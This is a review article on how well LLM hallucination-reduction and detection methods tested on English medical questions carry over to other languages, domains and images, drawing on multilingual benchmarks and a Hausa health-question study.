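# Do factuality methods tested on English medical questions work in other languages, in other domains and with images?

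## What factuality methods do, and how they are tested on English medical questions

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Such models answer medical questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination if it is false or if the model's source document or image does not support it.

*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. Asked what causes pneumonia, a model answers that long exposure to cold air does, and that the fat in dairy products builds up mucus in which bacteria thrive. The answer recommends keeping out of the cold and limiting dairy. Pneumonia is usually a bacterial or viral infection, but the answer mentions germs only in passing, and it is written in the tone of a clinic leaflet.

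A factuality method is any technique meant to reduce or detect hallucinations. Much of the medical evidence for these methods comes from written questions in English. How each method works partly determines whether it also helps a patient who writes in Hausa, a lawyer checking a precedent or a radiologist reading a chest X-ray.

Studies also differ in what they count as a hallucination, so a hallucination rate from one study is a poor guide to the rate in another. *Can We Trust AI Doctors?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the medical literature, includes omissions. If someone with a cold asks about a runny nose, and a model tells them to drink cold water and ignores the runny nose, both the bad advice and the omission count. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) targets only "confabulations", false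 answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next.

### The main kinds of method

Retrieval means finding documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. The documents may be textbook passages, guidelines or database entries, and the model itself stays unchanged. In their survey, Zhu and colleagues report that retrieval improves factual accuracy in medicine, but warn that a model that relies too heavily on the retrieved documents can make mistakes when the search is poor.

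Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues use the cancer drug sotorasib as an example. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes names the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, though only the random seed has changed. Such disagreement suggests the answers are unreliable. The comparison needs only the model's outputs, but it takes several times as much computation per question.

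Probes can check an answer without asking the model the same question repeatedly. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to predict whether the answer is false. Training one usually requires examples of true and false answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the need for these examples by training the probe to predict how much repeated answers would disagree. Steering, a related method, adds a vector to the activations to change the answer.

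Some methods change decoding, the step that turns the model's predicted probabilities into words. Contrastive decoding picks each word by comparing the model's normal predictions with those made when the model or its input is deliberately weakened. The theory is that words that are still likely after the weakening depend little on the evidence.

Self-checking prompts are written instructions that require fewer resources than the methods above. They range from one line of caution to a routine in which the model drafts an answer, checks it and revises it. In a variant called P(True), the model reads a list of its own sampled answers and judges whether the leading one is true. The probability it assigns to "true" serves as a confidence score.

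Fine-tuning permanently changes a model by continuing its training on chosen examples. Developers of medical models have used it to favour clinically coherent answers. However, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that some fine-tuning makes a model less able to avoid hallucination, perhaps because the training rewards answers that please the user.

These approaches need different degrees of access to the model. Anyone can add a prompt or repeat a question, even with a frontier model (one of the strongest of its time) that runs on its developer's servers. Probes and steering need the model's internals, which in practice usually means a model whose weights are public. Studies of prompts and studies of probes therefore often use different models, which makes it harder to compare the methods across languages.

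### Semantic entropy

Comparing the text of repeated answers is a poor way to measure disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a measure that ignores wording, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. The method samples several answers to a question, clusters them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the clusters.

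For a question $x$ whose answers fall into clusters $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, the formula is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

where $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer belongs to cluster $i$. The full version of the method works this out from the probabilities the model assigned to each sampled answer. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of the samples in each cluster, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

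Take an invented case with ten samples, the number they used for sentence-length answers. Seven answers say that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, two say KRAS G12D, and one names some other protein. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80$$

The entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 if each had a different meaning. Entropy computed on exact wording would also be about 2.30 if all ten answers were worded differently, but most of that figure would reflect differences in wording rather than meaning, because the seven correct answers mean the same thing.

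The clustering step is the difficult part. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this, and Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the task. The judgment can be too strict even in English. When a model dated the launch of a British television service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the clustering separated these answers, which made the model look uncertain. A second model that is weak in the language would probably make more of these splits, and would also merge some answers that differ in meaning. The method is easier to move to a new setting because it needs no examples of hallucinations to learn from, but it does need a second model that works well in the language.

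Farquhar and colleagues note that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. If all ten sampled answers attribute pneumonia to cold air, the entropy is zero, whatever the language.

### Scoring a detector

A detector such as semantic entropy gives each answer a score, and researchers usually evaluate those scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

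Suppose a model gives two false answers, with semantic entropies of 0.80 and 0.33, and three true ones, with entropies of 0, 0 and 0.69. The false answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments, which covered five sets of questions, only one of them from the life sciences.

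The AUROC is calculated only from pairs of one true and one false answer, so it does not change simply because false answers become more common. This makes it convenient for comparing languages in which a model errs at different rates. However, using a detector requires choosing a cut-off above which it flags an answer, and a cut-off that suits English may flag far too many or too few answers in another language, even if the AUROC is the same.

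### Two English medical results

*ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of retrieval that draws on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "interstitial cystitis – phenotype present – nocturia". The system first classifies the question by medical topic and breaks it into up to three smaller questions. For each smaller question, it picks 15 facts from the graph and reasons only from those. If the facts are incomplete, the model may propose missing links, and a second model trained for this task accepts or rejects each one. If the graph yields nothing, the system uses the language model's general knowledge.

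The comparison used seven sets of medical questions and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights. GPT-4o scored how far each short answer conflicted with the reference answer. The average inconsistency score fell 43%, from 46.2 to 26.4, and accuracy on short answers rose from 31.5% to 36.0%.

The score of 46.2 is for KGARevion, another system built on the same knowledge graph, so the result shows that one graph method beat another but not how much either improved on the language model alone. The scores come from a model judge, a language model that grades another's answers, and Lee and colleagues advise reading them as relative. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by medical topic, in which no topic averages above about 7 on what looks like the same scale.

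The paper's other results are less favourable. On MedHallu (a different benchmark from MedHalu), accuracy rose from 10% to 43.5%, but the hallucination rate fell only from 90% to 89%. On PubMedQA, where the graph held little relevant evidence, short-answer accuracy fell from 53.5% to 44.7%. On questions whose correct answer is "none of the above", hallucination rose slightly, from 78% to about 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a system confined to a few facts tends to choose the most plausible option among them even when it should decline to answer.

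The paper also states that its principle generalizes to other structured domains, although all its experiments are medical. The system may work poorly in other languages because it finds medical terms in the question with English-language software, approximate spelling matches and a hand-made list of synonyms that maps "Tylenol" to "acetaminophen". Without translation, a question in Amharic script would give that step almost nothing to match, and the system would probably fall back on the language model's general knowledge without warning the user.

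The other result concerns a much simpler method. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or disease, and physicians checked them. They gave the cases to six models under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. The first condition used standard settings. The second added a cautionary prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. The third set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

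An output counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. On average, the six models hallucinated in 66% of cases under standard settings and 44% with the caution. For GPT-4o, the best performer, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. This would be expected if the models hallucinate because they accept a false premise, since removing randomness doesn't correct the premise.

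This is a cleaner comparison than the knowledge-graph study because it tested the same models on the same cases with and without the method. But every case contained a planted falsehood, so the study cannot show how often the warning in the prompt leads a model to doubt a real but unfamiliar medical test. The prompt also warns specifically about false information in the question, which is the kind of error the study planted. The same warning may not prevent errors like the pneumonia answer, where the question was fine and the model introduced the error.

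*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the study by Omar and colleagues among those that do not mimic real-world use, because it involves intentional misrepresentation. Omar and colleagues can reply that wrong details also get into medical records by accident, and that a model cannot distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones. But they chose details that do not exist, while ordinary slips, such as a wrong dose or the wrong side of the body, mostly involve things that do.

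### What two benchmarks leave open

For MedHalu, the source of the pneumonia answer, Agarwal and colleagues collected 2,077 health questions, many from members of the public, and had GPT-3.5 write an answer to each. About three quarters of the answers are deliberately false, so the benchmark measures how well people and models spot hallucinations, not how often models produce them. Thirty people with medical training, all native English speakers living in the UK, checked a sample of 500.

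GPT-4 detected errors poorly. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.57, 0.52 and 0.55 on the benchmark's three sets of questions. The scores rose to 0.64, 0.57 and 0.62 when Agarwal and colleagues added a medical expert's written reasoning to the prompt. But that reasoning was about the same answer GPT-4 was judging, so it may have revealed whether the answer was correct.

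In their limitations section, they note that all the questions are in English and that how models would hallucinate on health questions in other languages is "unknown". They propose translating the questions and mention talks with doctors in India about a version in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. They also leave images and video to later work. They say that the errors might differ in another language, but it is a separate question whether the experts' reasoning would still help a model find those errors.

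*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) presents Med-HallMark, a benchmark for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It has 7,341 items based on medical images. Three doctors reviewed the labels, which grade errors by clinical severity, from naming the wrong organ down to misidentifying the type of scan.

The paper argues that existing measures for everyday pictures do not carry over to medicine, since they mostly count objects that the model invented. It gives the example of a model that is asked about the function of an organ in an image and describes the bladder, when the correct answer describes digestion. The model may have misread the image, or it may have recognized the organ and got the physiology wrong. Retrieving a textbook page could fix the physiology but not the misreading. Med-HallMark's categories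 cover the task, the way a question is put and the severity of the error. It does not vary the language, so it provides little evidence about how models handle a question in Kazakh about a scan.

### Comparing gains

To find out whether a method transfers, one has to measure what it adds in English, measure what it adds in the new setting, and compare the two. Call the score with the method minus the score without it, for the same model and questions, the gain. The quantity of interest is then

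$$\text{gain in the new setting} - \text{gain in English}$$

A result near zero means the method kept its benefit, and a result well below zero means it lost some of that benefit. When the score is an error rate, a decrease counts as a gain.

The base error rate is how often a model errs without any factuality method. It doesn't show whether a method works in a new setting, which depends on how far the method lowers that rate. Suppose a model gets 30% of medical questions wrong in English and 50% in Kazakh. In English, a method lowers the error rate to 20%, a gain of 10 points. In Kazakh, it might lower the rate to 48%, 40% or 30%, which are gains of 2, 10 and 20 points. In the first case the method has lost most of its effect, in the second it works as well as in English but on a weaker model, and in the third it works better. Kazakh speakers still get more wrong answers than English speakers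 in all three cases.

The planted-detail test provides a real example, though it involves a change of model rather than language. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o.

| Model | Error rate without caution | Error rate with caution | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, average | 66% | 44% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 |
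| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 57 |

Without the caution, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, but adding it helped GPT-5 nearly twice as much. Base error rates also depend heavily on the test. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, hallucinated 1.6% of the time in difficult healthcare conversations. That is far below 65%, but both figures can be right, because only the test that produced the 65% figure includes an invented disease.

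A method's gain can be measured in percentage points or as the proportion of errors it removes. A method that cuts errors from 40% to 20% in one language and from 10% to 5% in another halves them in both, but the gain is 20 points in the first and 5 in the second. The caution helped GPT-5 more than GPT-4o by either measure, removing 88% of GPT-5's errors and 57% of GPT-4o's. In closer cases, the choice of measure can determine which gain looks larger, so a careful study reports both.

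Chance alone can produce a large difference between a method's gains in two languages, because the comparison involves four error rates, each with a margin of error. With 300 questions and error rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 5.8 points if the four runs are independent, so the gains would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Asking the same questions in both languages (parallel questions) usually narrows that margin, and it also rules out the possibility that one language got harder questions.

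Detectors are compared across languages by AUROC, and the likely reasons for a lower AUROC depend on whether the detector is trained on labelled examples. Semantic entropy is not, so a lower AUROC in a new language points to the clustering, or to errors that the model repeats consistently. If a probe trained on English answers fails in Hausa, the model's activations may contain no usable sign of falsehood in Hausa, or they may contain one that the English probe does not detect. Training a second probe on Hausa answers helps to separate these explanations. Without it, a study shows only that the English probe failed in Hausa.

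## Benchmarks that put the same medical question in several languages

Researchers test a model with parallel questions by translating a set of medical questions, giving every version to the model and comparing the scores. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 items into nine languages, from English and German to Swahili and Zulu, and tested 14 models. Only the translation could make the Zulu questions harder than the English ones.

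Most of the scoring is automatic. In a multiple-choice test, a program checks the model's chosen letter against the answer key. The key is the same in every language, so nobody needs to read Zulu to grade the Zulu answers. Free-text answers need a more complex method, such as a model judge or a program that matches the answer to a list of diseases.

These benchmarks measure base error rates in each language but don't test any factuality method, so they provide no gains to compare across languages. The scores are also only a rough measure of hallucination, because a wrong multiple-choice answer counts the same whether the model invented a fact, misread the question or guessed.

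### Rare diseases: almost no gap

A large study of rare genetic diseases found very little difference in diagnostic performance between languages. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) wrote up each of 4,917 published cases in English, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. They asked GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B (a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for medicine) for a ranked list of diagnoses.

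GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 19.9% of the English cases and in 16.9% to 20.6% of cases in the other languages. Meditron3-70B had the correct diagnosis among its first ten in 23.2% of English cases, its lowest score in any language, and in 28.0% of Dutch cases. The differences are statistically significant, as even small ones tend to be with nearly 5,000 cases, but the models don't consistently do better in English. GPT-4o's percentages exclude the cases in which it offered no diagnosis, one in English and 247 in Japanese. Counting those as failures lowers the Japanese figure only from 16.9% to 16.1%.

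The prompts probably help explain this result. Chimirri and colleagues built each case from a list of about 14 terms rather than from translated doctors' notes. The terms came from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms that experts had already translated, and software placed them in sentence templates. A Turkish prompt therefore contains little Turkish beyond these terms and some fixed sentences, and the model mainly has to recognize the terms. The prompts also asked for the diagnosis in English so that a program could match it to a disease database.

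Chimirri and colleagues acknowledge that lists of terms may miss difficulties specific to individual languages. Each of the ten languages also makes up roughly 1% or more of a large public web crawl, so the result may not extend to Hausa or Amharic.

### Clear gaps in Arabic, Swahili and Zulu

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions from MedAraBench, a collection of about 25,000 exam questions written in Arabic, and on English versions made with Google Translate. Five of the six models did clearly worse in Arabic.

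| Model | Correct in Arabic | Correct in English | Gap (points) | Tokens per Arabic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 0.5 | 2.39 |
| MedGemma-27B | 49.2% | 52.3% | 3.1 | not reported |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 50.3% | 57.8% | 7.5 | 2.06 |
| Meditron3-70B | 50.5% | 58.8% | 8.3 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 57.6% | 15.5 | 2.42 |
| Med42-70B | 33.6% | 53.2% | 19.6 | 2.42 |

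Meditron3-70B did no better in English than in other languages on the rare-disease cases, but it lost about 8 points here. These questions are full sentences, and the model has to understand how the parts fit together.

The gap between English and Arabic also grew as the task got harder. Abouzahir and colleagues looked more closely at their best and worst models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Med42-70B. Accuracy fell as the Arabic questions got longer but stayed fairly steady for the English ones. Both models did worse on material from the third year of medical school onwards, and the drop was larger in Arabic. They did relatively well on short, early-year Arabic questions, so they evidently can use some medical knowledge in Arabic.

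Average accuracy on HealMed's multiple-choice and logical-inference questions was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu, two low-resource languages (those with little text available for training models). *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models and found that nearly all lagged in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

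### Answers that resemble English Wikipedia

In *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A*, Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues (2025) built 2,901 health questions from facts that appear both in English Wikipedia and in its German, Italian, Turkish or Chinese edition. They put the questions to three models and scored how well each answer agreed with the two Wikipedia passages. The answers agreed more with the English passage even when the question was in another language. For example, when the question was in Turkish, Llama 3.3 scored 27.4 out of 100 against the Turkish passage and 30.9 against the English one.

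This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two steps in the scoring probably favour English. The scoring program works only in English, so Schlicht and colleagues translated the Turkish passages into English before scoring them. Where several English passages matched a fact, they kept the highest score.

The scores also measure agreement with Wikipedia rather than correctness. Llama's answers agreed more with English Wikipedia when the questions were in Turkish than when the same questions were in English (30.9 against 21.6), but Llama is unlikely to know more medicine in Turkish.

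The study gives better evidence on how much text is available in each language. Only about a third of the facts on the English pages also appear on the Turkish pages, and 7% appear on the Chinese pages. But the amount of material on a page predicted answer quality poorly, with correlations below 0.2 in German, Italian and Turkish and at most 0.34 in Chinese.

### How a tokenizer splits words

One proposed cause of language gaps is the way models take in text. A model works with tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. Developers commonly build the list like this:

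1. Start with single characters, or with the bytes that encode them.
2. Find the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text, and add the joined pair to the list.
3. Repeat until the list is full, usually at many thousands of pieces.
4. Split any new text by applying the same joins in the same order.

If the body of text is mostly English, common English letter sequences fill most of the list. A tokenizer might then split "inflammation" into two pieces, *infl* and *ammation*, but split the Arabic word for it, التهاب (*iltihab*), into three, *ilt*, *ha* and *b*, even though it has only six letters. (These splits are illustrative, since the exact pieces vary between tokenizers.) The model then has to derive the Arabic word's meaning from fragments that also occur in many unrelated words, and the question takes up more tokens than it would in English.

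Abouzahir and colleagues measured 2.1 to 2.5 tokens per Arabic word for five of their models, against 1.5 to 1.6 per English word. Some of the difference may come from grammar, because Arabic attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the next word.

There is little evidence that this fragmentation causes errors. Llama 3.3, Med42 and Meditron3 split Arabic almost identically, yet their gaps range from 8 to 20 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits it about as finely and has hardly any gap. Tokenization therefore doesn't explain why the gap varies between models. It may still contribute to the gap within a model, and the decline on long Arabic questions is consistent with that. Neither this study nor Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the tokenizer while keeping the rest of the model and its training the same. Yang and colleagues suggest fragmentation as one possible cause, alongside a shortage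 of general and medical training text.

### Translation errors

Bad translations could also explain a low score in Zulu. To test this, Chen and colleagues had two medical experts per language check every machine translation and correct it where necessary, and ran the models on both versions. The losses of 15 points in Swahili and 29 in Zulu come from the corrected version, so translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

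The corrections raised some scores and lowered others, with an average change of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so chance alone would push them above zero. Some question sets have only 75 items, and each model answered each item once, in most cases with some randomness. In Zulu, the experts changed only about 1% of the words, so much of the 5.8-point change may be noise unless those edits affected crucial terms.

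In the Arabic study, the English version is the unchecked translation, so translation errors would tend to lower the English scores and hide part of the gap. The sample question that Abouzahir and colleagues print, about the lining of the airways, contains such an error. One answer option describes basal cells, the stem cells of that lining, but Google Translate turned them into "basophils", a type of white blood cell, which made a true option false.

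Yang and colleagues also found that the gaps between languages depend on the language in which the questions were first written. When the questions were originally in English, most other languages scored significantly lower. When they were originally in Spanish, the differences among widely used languages were much smaller. The four African languages lagged in both cases. One possible explanation is that models do better on original text than on translations, which would add to English's advantage from training when the originals are in English and reduce it when they are in Spanish.

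### Local content, and cases where English is not best

*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning* tested GPT-4o and four Claude and Gemini models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and found that English did not consistently produce the highest score. The models were weak on embryology throughout, and they scored lower in several languages with less training text on questions that require spatial understanding of anatomy. However, Chen and colleagues classify one of the two benchmarks, XMedBench, as non-parallel, so another language may have outscored English because its questions were easier.

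An exam's country of origin also affects scores. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* tested four models on 562 Chinese radiation-oncology questions and a professional English translation. DeepSeek scored 85.2% in Chinese and 80.8% in English, while GPT scored about 75% in both. GPT therefore seems to have scored lower because it lacked knowledge of the exam's content, not because the questions were in Chinese.

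*Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question set* reports a more extreme case. Two DeepSeek configurations scored 98% and nearly 100% in Chinese but 67% and 77% in English, while GPT-4o scored 6 points higher in English. The near-perfect Chinese scores suggest that DeepSeek's training data included the questions or close copies. Translation would make a memorized question harder to recognize without changing its medical content.

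Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested five models on 114 Swiss practice questions in professional German, French and Italian versions, leaving out questions with images or video. They chose these questions because the answer key is not public, so models are less likely to have memorized them. Across the models, accuracy was similar in German and French and lower in Italian.

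Some of the errors concerned Swiss practice. For a toddler's first short seizure with fever, the answer key gave a same-day visit to the family doctor, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the nearest emergency centre. A question like this can lower a model's score in all three languages, so it doesn't by itself explain why scores were lower in Italian.

### Instructions and answer format

The language of the instructions can matter as much as the language of the question. When Strasser and colleagues switched the instructions to English but kept the question in German, French or Italian, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.8, although the two best models' results changed little. Abouzahir and colleagues used English instructions even for Arabic questions, because Arabic instructions had worked less well in early tests. Chen and colleagues always wrote the instructions in the same language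 as the question.

Part of the loss in Zulu may therefore come from models failing to follow instructions. Qwen3-32B got 1.3% right in Zulu on MedExpQA, a set of Spanish exam questions from the CasiMedicos collection, while guessing would have given about 20%. A score that low suggests that the model mostly failed to return a usable answer letter. That is a problem for Zulu speakers, but it doesn't show that the model gets medical facts wrong.

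Free-text answers avoid this problem but are harder to score. On the open questions in HealMed, a model judge's ratings fell by 0.9 points in Swahili and 1.3 in Zulu on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues compared the judge with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, using 45 answers in each. The judge matched the experts closely in Thai but rated the Japanese answers an average of 0.76 points lower than the experts did. Its accuracy in Swahili and Zulu, where its ratings fell most, is unknown.

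Abouzahir and colleagues conclude that the Arabic gap widens when models write out the answer instead of choosing a letter. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap did widen, from 0.5 to 6.2 points, but Med42's narrowed from 19.6 to 10.9. The letter and written gaps are not strictly comparable, because the written test measured how closely the text matched the reference answer.

### Model size

*CoT-X* (2025) translated a Japanese medical exam into Chinese and English and reported that differences between languages fell below 3 points in models with 32 billion parameters. But the paper's own figures for one of these models, Qwen3-32B, are 82.3% in Chinese and 78.3% in English, a difference of 4 points.

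Elsewhere, a model's size is a poor guide to its accuracy gap between languages. In the Arabic study, two models with under 30 billion parameters had smaller gaps than all three with 70 billion. Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was lower than in the other six languages by 26.8 points for Qwen2.5, which has 72 billion parameters, and by 9.7 points for Gemma 3, which has 27 billion. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their developers don't disclose the models' sizes or training data, so the reason for these smaller gaps is unclear. The three models fine-tuned for medicine still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

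### Stated confidence and explanations

Abouzahir and colleagues added two experiments that come closer to testing a method. In the first, they asked each model to state its confidence, which could serve as a simple error detector. Across all the models together, it failed in both languages, as higher confidence went with lower accuracy (correlations of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English). The paper doesn't report correlations for individual models, and the pooled ones could be negative just because weaker models state higher confidence. An AUROC for each model in each language would show whether confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

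In the second experiment, models were asked to give a short explanation before answering. Llama 3.3 gained 4.2 points in Arabic and 0.3 in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.2 points in Arabic but lost 17 in English, and Meditron3-70B lost more than 20 in both. A 70-token limit may have cut off some responses before the final answer letter.

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* made a similar comparison with 13 models. Asking the models to reason step by step, rather than just asking the question, raised average accuracy by about 1 point in English but lowered it by about 20 points in Spanish. With the plain question, accuracy was higher in Spanish than in English.

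## Answers rated by clinicians and native speakers

A multiple-choice exam always lists the correct answer, so it cannot show whether a model would have mentioned it unprompted. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compared what 24 AI systems recommended with specialists' ratings of 4,249 possible actions. The cases were based on real requests for specialist advice, and all the testing was in English. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

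An answer can also be unsafe without containing a major factual error. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, raters read 150 answers from each of three models to patients' respiratory questions. They found major safety errors in 15 of Grok 4.1's answers but major factual errors in 11, so at least four of the unsafe answers had no major factual error.

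One such danger is failing to tell a patient to see a doctor quickly. An, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, had two family doctors, two oncologists and a nurse judge four chatbots on 25 questions from cancer patients. The panel called an answer unsafe if, among other things, it failed to advise urgent review where the symptoms required it. The worst chatbot in English gave unsafe answers to 24% of the questions, and the worst in Traditional Chinese gave them to 20%. When they erred in English, the chatbots mostly pointed patients to unsuitable services or interpreted their condition too definitely, whereas in Chinese they tended to prescribe how to manage a disease or suggest unverified add-on therapies.

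Models can also write free-text answers in the wrong language, an error that doesn't show up when the answer is a multiple-choice letter. On the open questions in *HealMed*, 17.0% of the Swahili answers and 30.9% of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in another language. Those figures come from a model judge, so ratings by native speakers are better evidence.

### The Hausa study

Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, mainly in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, published in July 2026, wrote 12 questions in English, and a fluent speaker wrote matching versions in Hausa. Malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis each got four questions:

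- A recall question asks how to treat the disease.
- An emergency question describes a danger sign, such as a child with malaria who cannot drink. The model should send the patient for urgent care.
- A leading question invites a harmful action. A tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment.
- A traditional-remedy question asks whether a local preparation is enough.

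Five of the six models were local models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, quantised (stored at lower numerical precision) to fit on ordinary hardware. The sixth was a frontier model accessed through Google's Gemini service.

Two fluent Hausa speakers scored all 128 answers without seeing each other's scores. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial answer, 0 for one that was wrong, missing or unintelligible, and −1 for one that was actively harmful. They also recorded each answer's fluency and language, and whether it expressed suitable caution.

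The raters judged answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. Each question came with a point the answer had to include and a list of statements it must not make. For malaria, the guidelines require a test before treatment and an artemisinin-based combination drug, and they rule out chloroquine. For tuberculosis, they require six months of treatment, so telling the patient to stop after two counts as harmful whatever the rater thinks. A fixed standard is especially useful here because neither rater had clinical qualifications. It also avoids marking a model right for advice that suits another country, a problem illustrated by the Swiss exam question about a child's seizure.

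The five local models' average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model's score fell from 2.00 to 1.75. Among the local models, Gemma 2 fell the least, from 1.83 to 0.67, and Qwen2.5 fell the most, from 1.83 to −0.33.

The local models failed in different ways. MedGemma timed out on most Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family, and BioMistral produced text that the raters couldn't identify as any language. A missing answer scores 0, so the fall from 1.57 to −0.03 combines false medical statements with failures to answer and can't be read as a hallucination rate.

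### How far the Hausa result can be trusted

Six models answering twelve questions in two languages should have given 144 answers, but there are only 128 because some calls to the frontier model failed. We can tell from the published averages which answers are missing. For each disease in each language, the five local models give 20 answers, and all six models give 24. The Hausa averages for malaria (0.15) and sickle cell disease (−0.30) correspond to 3/20 and −6/20, while the tuberculosis average (0.33) corresponds to 8/24. These figures and the overall averages are consistent only if all eight of the frontier model's scored answers were about tuberculosis. Its four English answers were all correct, and in Hausa three were correct and one was partial.

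Removing those eight answers from the tuberculosis totals gives a fairer comparison.

| Models and questions | English | Hausa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models, all 12 questions | 1.57 | −0.03 | −1.60 |
| Five local models, 4 tuberculosis questions | 1.60 | 0.05 | −1.55 |
| Frontier model, 4 tuberculosis questions | 2.00 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The contrast still holds, but it is much narrower than the paper's conclusion that a frontier model answers "the same questions" competently in Hausa. The frontier model's performance is unknown on malaria and on sickle cell disease, where the local models' scores fell furthest (from 1.85 to −0.30).

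The raters agreed well on correctness but poorly on harm. Gabriel and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.70 for correctness and 0.98 for the language of the answer, but only 0.22 for harm. The raters did agree on 82.8% of the harm labels. But most answers were labelled harmless, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 78%.

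Nearly all of the 22 disagreements were over broken or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies. One rater called these replies harmful because the patient would not learn to seek help, and the other did not because they contained no dangerous advice. Under the original labels, the local models gave harmful answers to 38% of the Hausa questions and 5% of the English ones. Gabriel and colleagues then adopted a rule that useless text counts as harmful in an emergency but not elsewhere, which lowered the Hausa figure to 25%. They wrote the rule after seeing the disagreements, so it doesn't make the harm labels any more reliable.

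*AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, points out that if raters ignore the quality of the language, garbled text can pass for a safe refusal and make a model look safer than it is. But counting garbled text and confident bad advice as the same harm is also misleading, because a reader is more likely to act on the bad advice. Reporting the two separately would be more informative than either 38% or 25%.

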